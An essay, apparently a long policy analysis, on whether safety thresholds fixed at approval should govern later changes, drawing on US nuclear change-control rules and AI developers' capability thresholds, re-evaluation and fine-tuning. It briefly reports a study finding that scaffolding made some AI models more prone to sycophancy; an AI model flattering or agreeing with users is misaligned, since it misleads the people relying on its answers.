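# Whether safety thresholds set at the design stage should govern later changes to a system

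## Thresholds, modifications and three ways one can govern the other

Regulators and developers usually decide whether a complex system is safe enough shortly before it goes into service, using criteria already written down. The system keeps changing afterwards. Operators fit new pumps to a reactor, a manufacturer puts larger engines on an airliner, a medical firm updates its diagnostic software, and an AI company trains a released model further. Each field has had to decide whether the original criteria still govern the changed system, and their answers differ.

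Suppose an AI developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The model scores below the threshold at which the company's policy requires stronger safeguards, and the company releases it to a few hundred business customers. Six months later, the model has had further training on security reports, can run code and search the web, and is open to anyone with an email address. Nobody has repeated the test. Does the original result still count, and is the policy's threshold still set at the right level? Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, though they are easy to confuse.

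### The terms

A *threshold* is a stated value or condition that, once crossed, changes what a developer, operator or regulator must do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve AI companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of them. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry is typical. A model crosses this threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model.

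*Margin* is the difference between a measured or calculated value and its limit. If a regulator accepts up to 80 units of pressure in a pipe, and engineers calculate a peak of 70 in the worst accident, the margin is 10. The pipe might not burst until the pressure reaches 100. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (1997), a staff paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), distinguishes the accepted limit from the bursting point, partly because engineers know the bursting point only within a range.

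A *modification* is any change after approval to the system, its operating procedures or its conditions of use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the term broadly in its 2022 guide to modifying nuclear plants. It includes temporary jumper wires and rewritten operating procedures, but not the replacement of a worn valve with an equivalent one during maintenance. *Change control* is the procedure for describing, screening, assessing, approving and recording proposed modifications. For instance, an engineer who wants to reroute a cooling line writes up the proposal, colleagues who had no part in the design review it, and the plant records the decision even if the proposal is rejected.

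*Operational limits* are the conditions of use within which the original safety analysis holds. If the analysis assumed two working backup pumps, then "run only while both pumps work" is an operational limit. The IAEA treats any change to such limits as a modification of high safety significance. By that standard, opening an AI model to the public would be a serious modification even if its developer had not changed any code.

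A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A developer might argue that a model is safe for answering customers' billing questions because it cannot write working attack code, and attach the test results.

The remaining terms come from AI. *Fine-tuning* is training an already trained model on additional data or tasks, as when a hospital trains a general model on its own discharge letters. *Scaffolding* is the software around a model that lets it carry out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an external calculator that improves a system's mathematics. *Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do. For example, they may retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do.

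Fine-tuning and scaffolding therefore count as part of the test when an evaluator adds them before the system is approved for release, but as modifications when a customer adds them afterwards.

### Three readings

Under the *fixed limit* reading, the system must always satisfy the threshold, and nothing else about a change matters. The argument for this reading is that a limit reflects how much risk people have agreed to tolerate. If they would tolerate that risk from a brand-new system, it is hard to see why they should not tolerate it from one that used to be safer. The argument against it is that the people who approved the system may have insisted on a wide margin because they did not trust the calculation, so a change that uses up the margin also removes their protection against error.

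Under the *as-approved baseline* reading, a changed system must be at least as safe as the version that last won approval. This respects the basis for the approval, because a regulator who accepted a design with a low risk never considered the same design with a higher risk, and might have demanded something in return for it. But the reading restricts the safest designs most, since an excellent system may not be changed into a merely good one, even if it would still be safer than a mediocre system that is allowed to stay as it is. A designer who foresees this has some reason not to build, or at least not to claim, more safety than the limit requires.

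A *review trigger* determines only whether a new review is due. The American rule on changes to nuclear plants is of this kind, so, as the NRC staff put it, "A change can be safe, but still require review by NRC." AI developers' rules for repeating their evaluations mostly work the same way. A trigger is easy to apply because nobody has to settle first whether the changed system is acceptable. But the reviewer needs a standard to judge that by, and the trigger does not supply one. The reviewer must therefore still choose between the fixed limit and the baseline, unless some third standard is available.

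Suppose a regulator approves a system that scores 2 on a risk scale where higher is worse and the limit is 10, and a later change raises the score to 6. Under the fixed limit, the change passes because 6 is below 10. Under the baseline, it fails because 6 is worse than 2. If the rules require a new review whenever risk at least doubles, the change triggers a review, and whether the operator may keep it is still undecided.

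Other changes to the same system produce other patterns of disagreement:

| Change in risk | Fixed limit of 10 | As-approved baseline | Trigger at any doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 6 | Passes | Fails | Review due |
| From 2 to 3 | Passes | Fails | No review |
| From 6 to 11, after a review has accepted 6 | Fails | Fails | No review |

The bottom row is a problem for anyone who relies on a trigger alone. Once a review has accepted 6, later changes are compared with that figure, and a rise to 11 is less than a doubling. The system therefore exceeds its limit without triggering a review. A second trigger close to the limit would fix this, but it would in effect bring back the fixed limit.

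### Old thresholds and old test results

The example took for granted that somebody had measured the changed system. In the opening story nobody had.

A threshold is a decision about how much is too much, while a test result is an observation of one version of a system under one set of conditions, so either can go out of date without the other. OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry refers to novices and known threats, not to a particular version of a model, so it can apply to a fine-tuned version as readily as to the original. A test result applies only to the version tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on graded access to advanced models, points out that when anyone can download and alter a model, the developer has evaluated one specific artifact, and altered versions might not have passed.

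A change can also cast doubt on the threshold while leaving the result valid. If the company changes only who may use the model, the measured hacking skill stays the same. But the threshold may no longer be appropriate if the company had accepted a moderate level of skill because every customer had signed a contract and shown identification. In the opening story, the extra training and the tools cast doubt on the result, and the new users cast doubt on the threshold.

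New users can also undermine a test result if they bring abilities that the testers did not allow for, which makes that division a little too simple. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quotes, matches elicitation effort to the access that attackers are likely to have, and includes fine-tuning in the test if the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour). A test designed for customers who can only type questions gives little evidence of what they could do if they were able to retrain the model.

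How much of an old test result still applies after a modification therefore depends on how hard the original testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. If they gave the model better tools than any it later acquired, the result may still cover the modified version. OpenAI does not rely on this and treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving.

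Evaluators also cannot correct an old result by adding a standard allowance for the modification. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that scaffolding made some models more resistant to sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and made others less resistant. An evaluator who had not rerun the sycophancy test would have had to guess the direction of the effect for each model. The experiment did not test dangerous capabilities, so it is weak evidence about them.

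Rerunning the test after a modification can mislead evaluators if the test has also changed, and the baseline reading is the most exposed to this problem. Suppose the evaluators find a risk of 2 before the modification and 6 after, but used much stronger elicitation the second time. Some of the increase, conceivably all of it, comes from the better test. The NRC staff met the same problem in reactor calculations and held that a comparison between two different methods was not valid; an operator who adopts a new method has to run it on the plant both with and without the change. AI evaluators have more trouble keeping the method constant. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety scores after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. That much noise can hide a small real decline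 in safety or suggest one that didn't happen.

The threshold may also have changed. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, compares an earlier rule, which barred external release of a high-risk model, with a later one, which allows deployment if mitigations are sufficient. Anyone asking whether a modified model still meets the threshold therefore has to specify which version of the framework they mean.

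### Many small changes

A single large modification is hard to miss. Someone has to propose it, others can refuse it, and people argue over which standard to apply. A long series of small modifications may never prompt that argument.

If each modification raises the risk of the earlier system by a quarter, its risk goes from 2 to 2.5 after one change, about 3.1 after two, and about 11.9 after eight, which is beyond the limit of 10. No single change comes near the doubling that would trigger a review. Two rules with almost identical wording can give different results here. A rule that compares each version with the one just before it never triggers a review. A rule that compares each version with the last one a reviewer examined triggers a review at the fourth change, when the risk reaches about 4.9.

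The baseline reading forbids even the first increase, but in practice an assessor may be unable to tell 2.5 from 2, or may approve increases that seem negligible. If each approved version then becomes the new baseline, the standard loosens with every increase. The fixed limit stays the same, but it catches the drift only at the eighth change, and only if someone measures the whole system each time rather than just the part that changed.

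Small changes can also interact. Giving a model a web browser might add little risk, and so might letting it run code, but a model with both can download an attack tool and run it. The IAEA guide says reviewers of a new modification should take into account the temporary ones already in place, and warns that a new modification can inadvertently undo an earlier improvement. It also requires periodic reviews of whether the plant's safety analysis still holds given the accumulated changes.

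These provisions depend on one organisation knowing about all the changes, as the operator of a nuclear plant would. A downloadable AI model may instead pass through a series of people who don't know each other, each of whom alters it and uploads it again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes provenance becoming harder to trace and accountability weakening at every step. Each person could make a change they consider acceptable, and nobody would be responsible for the cumulative change.

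### The nine cases

Real approvals are messier than the invented numbers used to illustrate the three readings. A case is useful for comparison if it has an approval at a known point, a later change (or a rule written for such changes), and a public record of what people compared with what. Nine cases meet these conditions. Two concern nuclear power, and one each concerns aviation, medical software and the upkeep of safety cases. The other four come from AI: experiments on modified models, a European law on when a modified model counts as new, developers' own rules for retesting, and two chatbot updates that went wrong. Each of the three readings is used in at least one of the nine cases.

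The selection of cases is biased towards accidents, because accidents lead to inquiries that publish documents, whereas a modification that caused no trouble tends to leave a thin file that nobody outside the company reads. The cases can therefore show how a reading fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

Four questions apply to each case. The first is what the threshold measured, because limits on the probability of an accident, a model's skill and computing power behave quite differently when a system changes. The second is what people compared the change with, which could be the original limit, the last approved version, the immediately preceding version or nothing. The third is who decided, and whether that person gained from the answer. The fourth is what went wrong, and whether the fault lay in the reading of the threshold itself or only in how someone applied it.

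## Nuclear plants: which changes an operator may make without approval

The operator of an American nuclear reactor may change the plant without approval unless the change meets one of a short list of conditions, in which case the operator must first obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule's official title is *Changes, tests, and experiments*, but engineers and regulators usually call it 10 CFR 50.59, after its number in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor as reactor regulator, issued the first version in 1962.

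The operator decides whether a change needs approval. The rule as a whole is a threshold for prior approval "rather than a safety or acceptability test", as the NRC staff put it in 1997. But some of its conditions compare the changed plant with the plant as last described, and one of them protects a fixed limit.

### The safety analysis report

To get a licence, a company submits a final safety analysis report. The report describes the plant's equipment, how each part must perform, and the calculations that show how the plant would cope with a list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. The operator has to keep the report up to date and compares each proposed change with it. Changes made since the last update count as part of the report even if the operator has not yet written them in, so each new change is compared with a baseline that includes all the earlier ones.

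Suppose an operator wants to replace a pump that sends water to the core in an emergency, and the new pump takes fifteen seconds to reach full flow instead of ten. The operator first asks whether this is a "change" under the rule, meaning that it affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how people operate it, or a calculation that shows it will work. Replacing the pump qualifies because the accident calculation assumed ten seconds. A revised calculation can also qualify, even if nobody touches any equipment, but repainting the canteen would not.

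Next, the operator checks whether the pump would require an amendment to the technical specifications, and whether another regulation has more specific criteria for this kind of change. If neither applies, it checks the pump against eight criteria. If the pump meets none of them, the operator writes down why and can then install and use it. The operator must keep this record for the life of the licence and send the NRC a brief description of the change at least every 24 months, so the regulator may learn of the change long after the pump enters service.

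Screening depends on the report being complete. The NRC staff admitted in 1997 that neither the industry nor the agency had made sure that the reports included all new analyses. Operators had not always described the modifications they made in response to new requirements, so later changes to the undescribed parts could escape screening. Some operators had also deleted material they considered unnecessary. The staff held that they could remove it only as a direct result of a change to the plant or its procedures.

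### Technical specifications

Technical specifications are the operational limits written into the licence. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires them to include safety limits (such as the highest permitted pressure in the cooling system), the settings at which protective devices must act, the minimum equipment that must be working, and the tests that show it works. A typical specification requires two working emergency diesel generators. If one fails, the operator must repair it within a set time, often 72 hours, or begin shutting the reactor down.

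The operator cannot change any of these limits alone, even to make the plant safer. If it buys a more reliable generator and wants a longer repair time in return, it has to apply for an amendment. While it waits, it may install the new equipment at its own risk, provided the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The NRC accepted this in *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), after utilities complained that large installations can take years and that waiting for approval before starting was too restrictive. If the NRC later rejects the modification, the operator has to revise it or do without the benefit.

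### The eight criteria

Even if a change leaves the technical specifications alone, the operator needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. make an accident that the report has analysed more frequent, by more than a minimal amount;
2. make important safety equipment more likely to malfunction, by more than a minimal amount;
3. worsen the consequences of an analysed accident by more than a minimal amount;
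4. worsen the consequences of an equipment malfunction by more than a minimal amount;
5. make possible an accident of a type that the report has not analysed;
6. make possible an equipment malfunction with a result that the report has not analysed;
7. exceed or alter a design basis limit for a fission product barrier;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the report used.

The first four criteria compare the changed plant with the updated report and allow minimal increases. They work only for hazards already analysed, because a comparison needs a starting value. The fifth and sixth cover hazards that nobody has analysed. If the slow pump could overheat and flood a room of electrical switches, and nobody had ever analysed that flood, the operator would have no earlier figure to compare with and would have to go to the NRC.

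The last two criteria are vii and viii. Criterion vii concerns the physical barriers that keep radioactive material away from people. Most American reactors have three: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. Under this criterion, an operator may use the margin below a barrier's design limit, but it needs approval to exceed or change the limit. Suppose the report lists a design limit of 400 kilopascals for a containment building and a calculated peak of 300 in the worst accident. A change that raises the peak to 380 passes, although it uses up four-fifths of the margin. A change that raises the peak to 410 fails. So does a proposal to raise the limit to 450, even if the operator's engineers are certain that the walls could withstand the pressure.

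Criterion viii stops an operator from getting around that protection by changing the calculation. Without it, an operator that calculated a peak of 410 could switch to a less cautious computer program, obtain 370 and declare the limit met. Under the criterion, an operator may alter an element of the existing method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, which here means a higher calculated pressure. It may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

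A reactor's safety analysis contains two kinds of margin. One is the gap between the calculated value and the limit. The other is caution built into the calculation, such as an assumption that more cooling water is lost than engineers expect. Criterion vii lets the operator use up the gap, while criterion viii keeps most of the built-in caution under the NRC's control. To judge how much protection a plant has left, an inspector would need to know how the engineers calculated the 380 kilopascals, as well as the 400-kilopascal limit.

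### Millstone and the rewriting of the rule

The present criteria came out of a dispute that began at Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut. During refuelling, crews move used fuel into a pool of water, where it keeps giving off heat. Millstone's safety analysis assumed that crews would normally move about a third of the core, but they routinely moved all of it, which put far more heat into the pool at once. In 1995 the NRC recognised that the plant had been refuelling outside its design basis, and the NRC's chairman questioned whether the system for letting operators make their own changes was working.

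Millstone shows a weakness in any trigger for review that an operator applies to itself. A new pump comes with a purchase order and a drawing that somebody has to sign for, but a refuelling practice can drift away from the documents without anyone proposing a change, and then nobody screens it.

The NRC staff held in 1997 that an operator who finds a defect and does not fix it at the first reasonable opportunity has made a *de facto* change, and must evaluate it like any other change. If leaving the defect in place required NRC approval, a running plant could normally keep running, provided the necessary equipment still worked and the operator applied for an amendment within days. A plant that had shut down could not restart until the operator fixed the defect or the NRC approved it.

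The staff's review after Millstone found that most day-to-day trouble came from wording that the agency and the operators interpreted differently. The old rule required approval for any change that reduced "the margin of safety as defined in the basis for any technical specification". It did not specify the point from which to measure the reduction, or where in a plant's documents to find the margin. In the containment example, the peak rises from 300 to 380 under a limit of 400. The margin shrinks from 100 to 20 if it is measured from the old calculated value, but there is no reduction if the test is whether the plant still meets its limit.

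The staff chose the second interpretation and proposed treating margin as reduced only when the plant no longer met the limit the NRC had accepted. But if neither the licence nor the staff's evaluation had stated a limit, the calculated value in the safety analysis report would serve as one. A plant with a calculated value of 300 and a written limit of 400 could therefore rise to 380 without review under this provision, while an otherwise identical plant with no written limit could not go above 300. The thoroughness of a reviewer decades earlier would have determined whether the fixed limit or the as-approved baseline governed a change.

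The other dispute was about small increases in the probability or consequences of an accident. Under the old wording, a change needed approval if either "may be increased". The staff took this literally, so any rise in the calculated dose required approval, as did uncertainty about whether a probability had gone up. Industry guidance from 1989 allowed some increases in dose without review, and the staff warned that operators who followed it on this point could face enforcement action.

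Zero tolerance is simple to state, and it prevents successive changes from gradually making a plant less safe. It can also be very expensive for what it achieves. The staff conceded that changes with "little true safety significance" had to go through a full licence amendment under this standard, and raised the possibility of exempting negligible increases. But "negligible" is harder to define than "zero", and negligible increases can add up.

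In October 1999 the NRC replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase", and the old margin wording with criteria vii and viii. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", the old name for a change that needed approval, because the phrase led people to confuse a need for review with a finding of danger. Of the sixty organisations and individuals that had commented on the draft, thirty-five were utilities with power reactors, and forty endorsed the comments of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. A few argued that no revision was necessary because the institute's guidance was good enough.

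### Ten small changes

The institute's guidance, a document called NEI 96-07, gives "minimal" a number where radiation doses are concerned. An increase counts as minimal if it is at most a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. The limit for a severe accident is commonly 25 rem to a person at the edge of the site. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and an average American receives about 0.6 in a year from all sources.)

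If a plant's calculated dose is 10 rem, the gap to the 25 rem limit is 15 rem, and the first change may add up to 1.5 rem. If it adds the full amount, the dose rises to 11.5 rem and the gap shrinks to 13.5 rem, so the next change may add up to 1.35 rem. If every change uses its full allowance, the dose after *n* changes is 25 − 15 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

| Changes made | Calculated dose (rem) | Most that the next change may add (rem) |
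|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 16.1 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 23.2 | 0.18 |

After ten changes the dose has nearly doubled, but none of them raised the dose enough to need approval. A single change with the same total effect would have added 9.8 rem, more than six times the increase allowed without approval. An operator could therefore avoid a review by dividing a large change into small ones, if the parts could plausibly stand alone. Commenters on the 1999 rule wanted to evaluate related changes together, which helps an operator whenever one part of a project lowers the dose and another raises it.

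The formula's allowance shrinks as the dose approaches the limit, so changes made under it can never push the dose past the limit, however many there are. This is a clear strength, which a trigger based on percentage growth does not share. The guidance also caps the new dose at the value that the NRC's handbook for reviewers gives for the particular accident. For some accidents, that value is far below the general limit. For a dropped fuel assembly, it is about a quarter of the general limit, so a plant with a calculated dose of 10 rem from that accident would have no allowance.

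Within those caps, the formula allows larger increases for plants that start further from the limit. A plant at 10 rem may add 1.5 rem, while a plant at 20 rem may add only 0.5 rem. The as-approved baseline, by contrast, restricts the safest designs most.

The increase to 19.8 rem is a problem only if the NRC accepted 10 rem partly because it left plenty of room for error. If so, the operator has used up about two-thirds of that room without asking the NRC. Criterion viii offers some protection, since the operator must have calculated the 19.8 with the original method, a more cautious version of it, or one that the NRC has approved. But it protects only against errors that the method's built-in caution covers.

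### The 2026 proposal to use risk figures

Operators can assess changes in dose with a formula, but the first two criteria, which cover the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions, rely more on engineering judgement. In July 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting operators use numerical risk results for these two criteria, as part of a rewrite of the agency's regulations that President Trump ordered in 2025. Using these results would be voluntary, and the other six criteria would still apply.

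The numbers would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident and estimates how often each would happen. Its outputs include *core damage frequency* (CDF), the estimated chance per reactor-year of an accident that damages the core, and *large early release frequency* (LERF), the estimated chance per reactor-year of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to take protective action. LERF is normally lower than CDF because the containment building stops or delays most releases.

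The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the expert panel that advises the NRC, gives the limits for changes made without approval. The increase in core damage frequency (CDF) from a change must be less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or one in two million, and the increase in large early release frequency (LERF) must be less than 5 × 10⁻⁸. Cumulative risk must stay below 10⁻⁴ for CDF, or one in ten thousand, and below 10⁻⁵ for LERF.

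The proposal thus combines a trigger for each change with a fixed limit on total risk, which restricts how far small increases can accumulate. Unlike in the dose formula, however, the permitted increase per change does not shrink as the total nears the limit. A plant with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁵ could make roughly 160 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching 10⁻⁴, five times its original estimated risk. Few operators would make 160 changes that all raised risk, so this is an upper bound. Because the proposed method is optional, an operator that reached the limit could still try to justify its next change by the older, qualitative methods.

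A whole-plant figure also changes what counts as a small increase. The existing criteria apply to accidents and equipment individually. Under the new route, a change could pass even if it made one kind of pump failure noticeably more likely, as long as that failure rarely led to core damage in the risk model. The NRC argues that this would direct attention to what matters for safety, and that a very small increase in calculated risk need not undermine the original basis for the licence. I find this persuasive only as far as the model is complete, because an accident sequence the modellers left out adds nothing to the total.

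The proposal has safeguards against this. The model must fully cover the proposed change, and the NRC must already have accepted the model in an earlier application. The operator must also show that the change preserves safety margins and defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to disaster. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the approach but found that the draft guidance covers the risk figures in detail and has little on how to judge margins and defence in depth. Those judgements are largely qualitative. NRC staff currently check them when reviewing an amendment, but under the new route the operator would make them alone. The committee recommended that the NRC focus on these judgements in its early audits and adjust the guidance if necessary.

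The committee also noted that updating the risk model can raise or lower a plant's CDF even when the plant itself has not changed. It thought that decades of peer review of these models had shown such concerns to be manageable.

The second part of the proposal would loosen criterion viii. An operator could change some methods of calculation without approval if the NRC had approved its programme for checking them. The programme would have to test whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether the results match experiments, and how large the remaining uncertainty is. The NRC argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting better tools, because even a more accurate method can require an amendment. This is a real drawback, but criterion vii relies on criterion viii, and an operator with more freedom to choose its methods has more influence over whether a calculated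 pressure comes out at 410 or 370. How well the limit held would then depend on how strictly the NRC had examined the programme.

The NRC expects the change to be particularly useful for new reactor designs, whose methods could be refined as operating data came in. Its advisory committee instead expects the change to suit established suppliers, because new designs lack the operating experience and test data that such a programme needs.

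As of early October 2026, the proposed changes were not in force, and operators still had to apply the existing eight criteria. The NRC published the proposal on 16 July 2026, and Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) gave 31 August as the deadline for comments. A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 29 December 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. That date may slip. Between July and September, the planned date for a companion rule on radiation protection moved from the end of December to mid-February 2027.

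### Plants licensed on risk analysis

The existing criteria suit a plant whose safety report contains a fixed list of accidents and a calculation for each. In some newer designs, the risk assessment helps determine which accidents the designers must plan for and which equipment matters most, so a change to the plant can alter the list as well as the results. For example, if a new valve makes a leak ten times rarer, the leak may move into a category with different requirements. Checking whether an "accident previously evaluated" has become more frequent would miss this change of category.

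The NRC issued a guide for these plants, RG 1.261, in June 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*, the agency acknowledges in the guide that the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59 may not readily apply to them. An operator that wants to use the alternative must prepare its own exemption requests and propose licence conditions to replace those criteria. The NRC then has to decide what to compare later changes with, which is harder for new reactors because many of their designers promise a risk far below the level the agency requires.

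## New reactors: must a plant stay as safe as its design promised?

Between 2009 and 2014 the NRC worked through this question for a group of large water-cooled reactors that companies hoped to build in the United States, such as the Westinghouse AP1000. The agency's goal for core damage frequency (CDF) was 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Engineers had estimated a CDF at or well below 10⁻⁶ for most of the new designs. An owner could make changes that raised such a plant's CDF tenfold and still stay well below the goal, but the plant would no longer be as safe as the one its designers had described to the NRC and the public.

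The Commission, the five-member panel that heads the NRC, had made statements that supported both sides. *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (SECY-10-0121), a 2010 policy paper by NRC staff, quotes what the Commission wrote in 1997 about the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. The Commission said that changes should not significantly erode the design's extra safety, though it admitted that it had no precise definition of that extra safety. It expected vendors and utilities to cooperate in maintaining it. In 1990, however, the Commission had rejected a staff proposal to hold new reactors to a CDF of 10⁻⁵, and in 2008 it said that its policy did not require advanced reactors to be safer than existing ones.

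### How the NRC measured a small increase

When an operator uses risk estimates to support a request for approval of a change, under 10 CFR 50.59 or another rule, the staff judge the request by the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 (RG 1.174). The change must comply with current regulations unless the operator is asking for an exemption. It must also be consistent with defence in depth and leave sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small and consistent with the Commission's safety goals, and the operator must monitor the effects of the change.

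RG 1.174 sorts increases in CDF and in large early release frequency (LERF) into three regions:

| Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the change |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Very small: normally acceptable, unless the plant's total risk may be well above the goals |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Small: acceptable if total CDF stays below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
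| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Normally unacceptable |

The boundaries come from the safety goals, so they are the same for every plant, however safe it was originally. The guide shows them on graphs whose horizontal axis is the plant's existing risk. At a public meeting recorded in the NRC's *Briefing on Alternative Risk Metrics for New Light Water Reactors* (2010), Ken Canavan of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, pointed out that this axis has no value marked at its lower end. He believed the omission was deliberate and meant that the regions also apply to plants with very low risk.

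Suppose a new plant starts with a CDF of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and its owner makes ten changes that each add 8 × 10⁻⁷. Every change counts as very small, although each adds four times the plant's original risk. Together they raise the CDF to 8.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 41 times its original value and about a twelfth of the goal. At an older plant with a CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same ten changes would raise the risk by 16 per cent. After its changes, the new plant would be about six times safer than the unmodified older plant, down from 250 times.

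RG 1.174 calls for reviewers to track the cumulative effect of changes but sets no numerical limit on it. Even added together, the ten changes could still pass if they satisfied the other principles, because a single increase of 8 × 10⁻⁶ counts as small and the plant's total risk would remain far below 10⁻⁴. The limit proposed in 2026 for changes made without approval, 5 × 10⁻⁷, is more than twice this plant's starting risk.

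### Equal limits or preserved safety

The NRC staff thought that an increase in core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁶, or even 10⁻⁷, was not small for a plant whose entire CDF was below 10⁻⁶. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting running plants, inspectors grade problems green, white, yellow or red, largely by how much each one raises CDF. Any grade above green brings extra scrutiny. The staff also warned that plants with very low risk might rarely or never receive a white finding, so their safety could decline a long way before the agency responded.

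The staff recommended Option 2, which was to work out specific changes to the guidance that would prevent a significant decrease in safety over a plant's life. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported this option. Option 1 was to leave the guidance as it was, and Option 3 was to lower the numerical limits for new reactors.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the same limits for all plants. Its director of risk assessment, Biff Bradley, told the commissioners in October 2010 that the limits came from the Commission's judgement of how safe is safe enough, so lower limits for new plants would amount to a new safety goal. He added that some older boiling water reactors had CDFs in the low 10⁻⁶ range, not far from those of the new designs, and the industry had not seen their margins erode under RG 1.174. Across all operating plants, CDF had fallen since the guide came into use.

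That record may not carry over to the new plants. Owners of older plants had used risk assessments to find and fix weaknesses that nobody had noticed when the plants were built. Designers of the new reactors had already used such assessments, and Bradley himself said they had removed most of the weaknesses. Owners of the new plants would therefore have fewer cheap improvements to offset changes that raised the risk.

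The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, took the opposite view. One of its representatives had told the staff that the public should get the benefit of the safer designs through stricter limits. At the October meeting, the group's Edwin Lyman said that if people accepted new plants because they were much safer, allowing the industry to undo the improvement would be a "bait and switch". He gave the example of the EPR, a large European design with a core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. NRC rules did not require a core catcher, and Lyman feared that an owner might later disable it on the grounds that this would have little effect on absolute risk. He also thought that very uncertain risk estimates are more useful for comparing relative risk than for measuring absolute risk.

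Canavan objected to this kind of proposal, arguing that if limits became so low that a safer plant earned no extra flexibility, its owner would ask, "why do I create margin?" The staff had listed the same drawback under Option 3. Companies that paid for additional safety expected more flexibility in return, but lower limits could leave them with less than the owners of older plants.

Suppose one designer offers a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁷ and another offers a cheaper one with a CDF of 10⁻⁵. If the NRC lets each owner double the plant's original CDF, the owner of the cheaper plant may add a hundred times as much risk as the owner of the safer one. The owner who paid more for a safer plant therefore has less freedom in running it.

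Lyman answered that the existing limits gave new plants more margin than they could use, so the NRC could lower the limits without removing the incentive. The numbers support him if the lower limit is the same for every new plant. A plant at 2 × 10⁻⁷ uses 0.2 per cent of a limit of 10⁻⁴ and would use 2 per cent of a limit of 10⁻⁵. Its designer would still gain by making the plant safer than the limit requires. The incentive argument is therefore a strong objection to binding each plant to its own estimate, but a much weaker objection to a stricter common limit.

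A stricter limit shared by all new plants has a different drawback, because it treats new and old plants unequally. Canavan expected some new reactors to share sites with old ones, and he wanted the same "speed limit" for all plants, with newer ones choosing to stay a little further below it. Commissioner William Ostendorff worried that stricter standards for new plants might make people think the old ones were unsafe. Lyman doubted this, because people already understand that older cars without airbags remain on the road. But if the limits for new plants became costly enough, companies might keep old reactors running longer instead of replacing them.

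### The five votes

The commissioners voted in writing in October and November 2010. Their reasons appear in the NRC's *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2011).

Chairman Gregory Jaczko supported the aim of Option 2. He wanted the staff to complete a full assessment within a year and identify changes to the guidance that would prevent a significant decrease in safety. He also noted that the safety goals compare nuclear risk with other risks people face. If other industries had become safer, the same goal might now require a lower CDF, but for old plants as well as new ones.

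George Apostolakis was the only commissioner to approve the staff's recommendation outright, though he wanted more information before anyone carried it out. He listed three considerations that the staff would have to reconcile, and acknowledged that some conflicted: the Commission expected new reactors to have greater margins of safety, it should give them more operational flexibility, and its goals already defined how safe was safe enough. He asked the staff either to define a "significant" loss of margin or to explain how they would confirm that none had occurred.

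Apostolakis also warned that the estimates might not stay low, because they left out the risk from earthquakes, tornadoes and other external events at particular sites. Estimates for existing plants had changed in a similar way when analysts recognised the importance of external events in the early 1980s and of accidents during shutdown several years later.

Kristine Svinicki rejected Option 2 and voted to keep the existing framework. She called regulating reactors that were safer than the rules had anticipated "a problem worth having". She wanted the staff to test their concerns against realistic cases, because she doubted that operators would casually take backup safety equipment out of service. She also thought it critical to define "significant", and expected that better risk estimates might make the staff's proposed revisions unnecessary.

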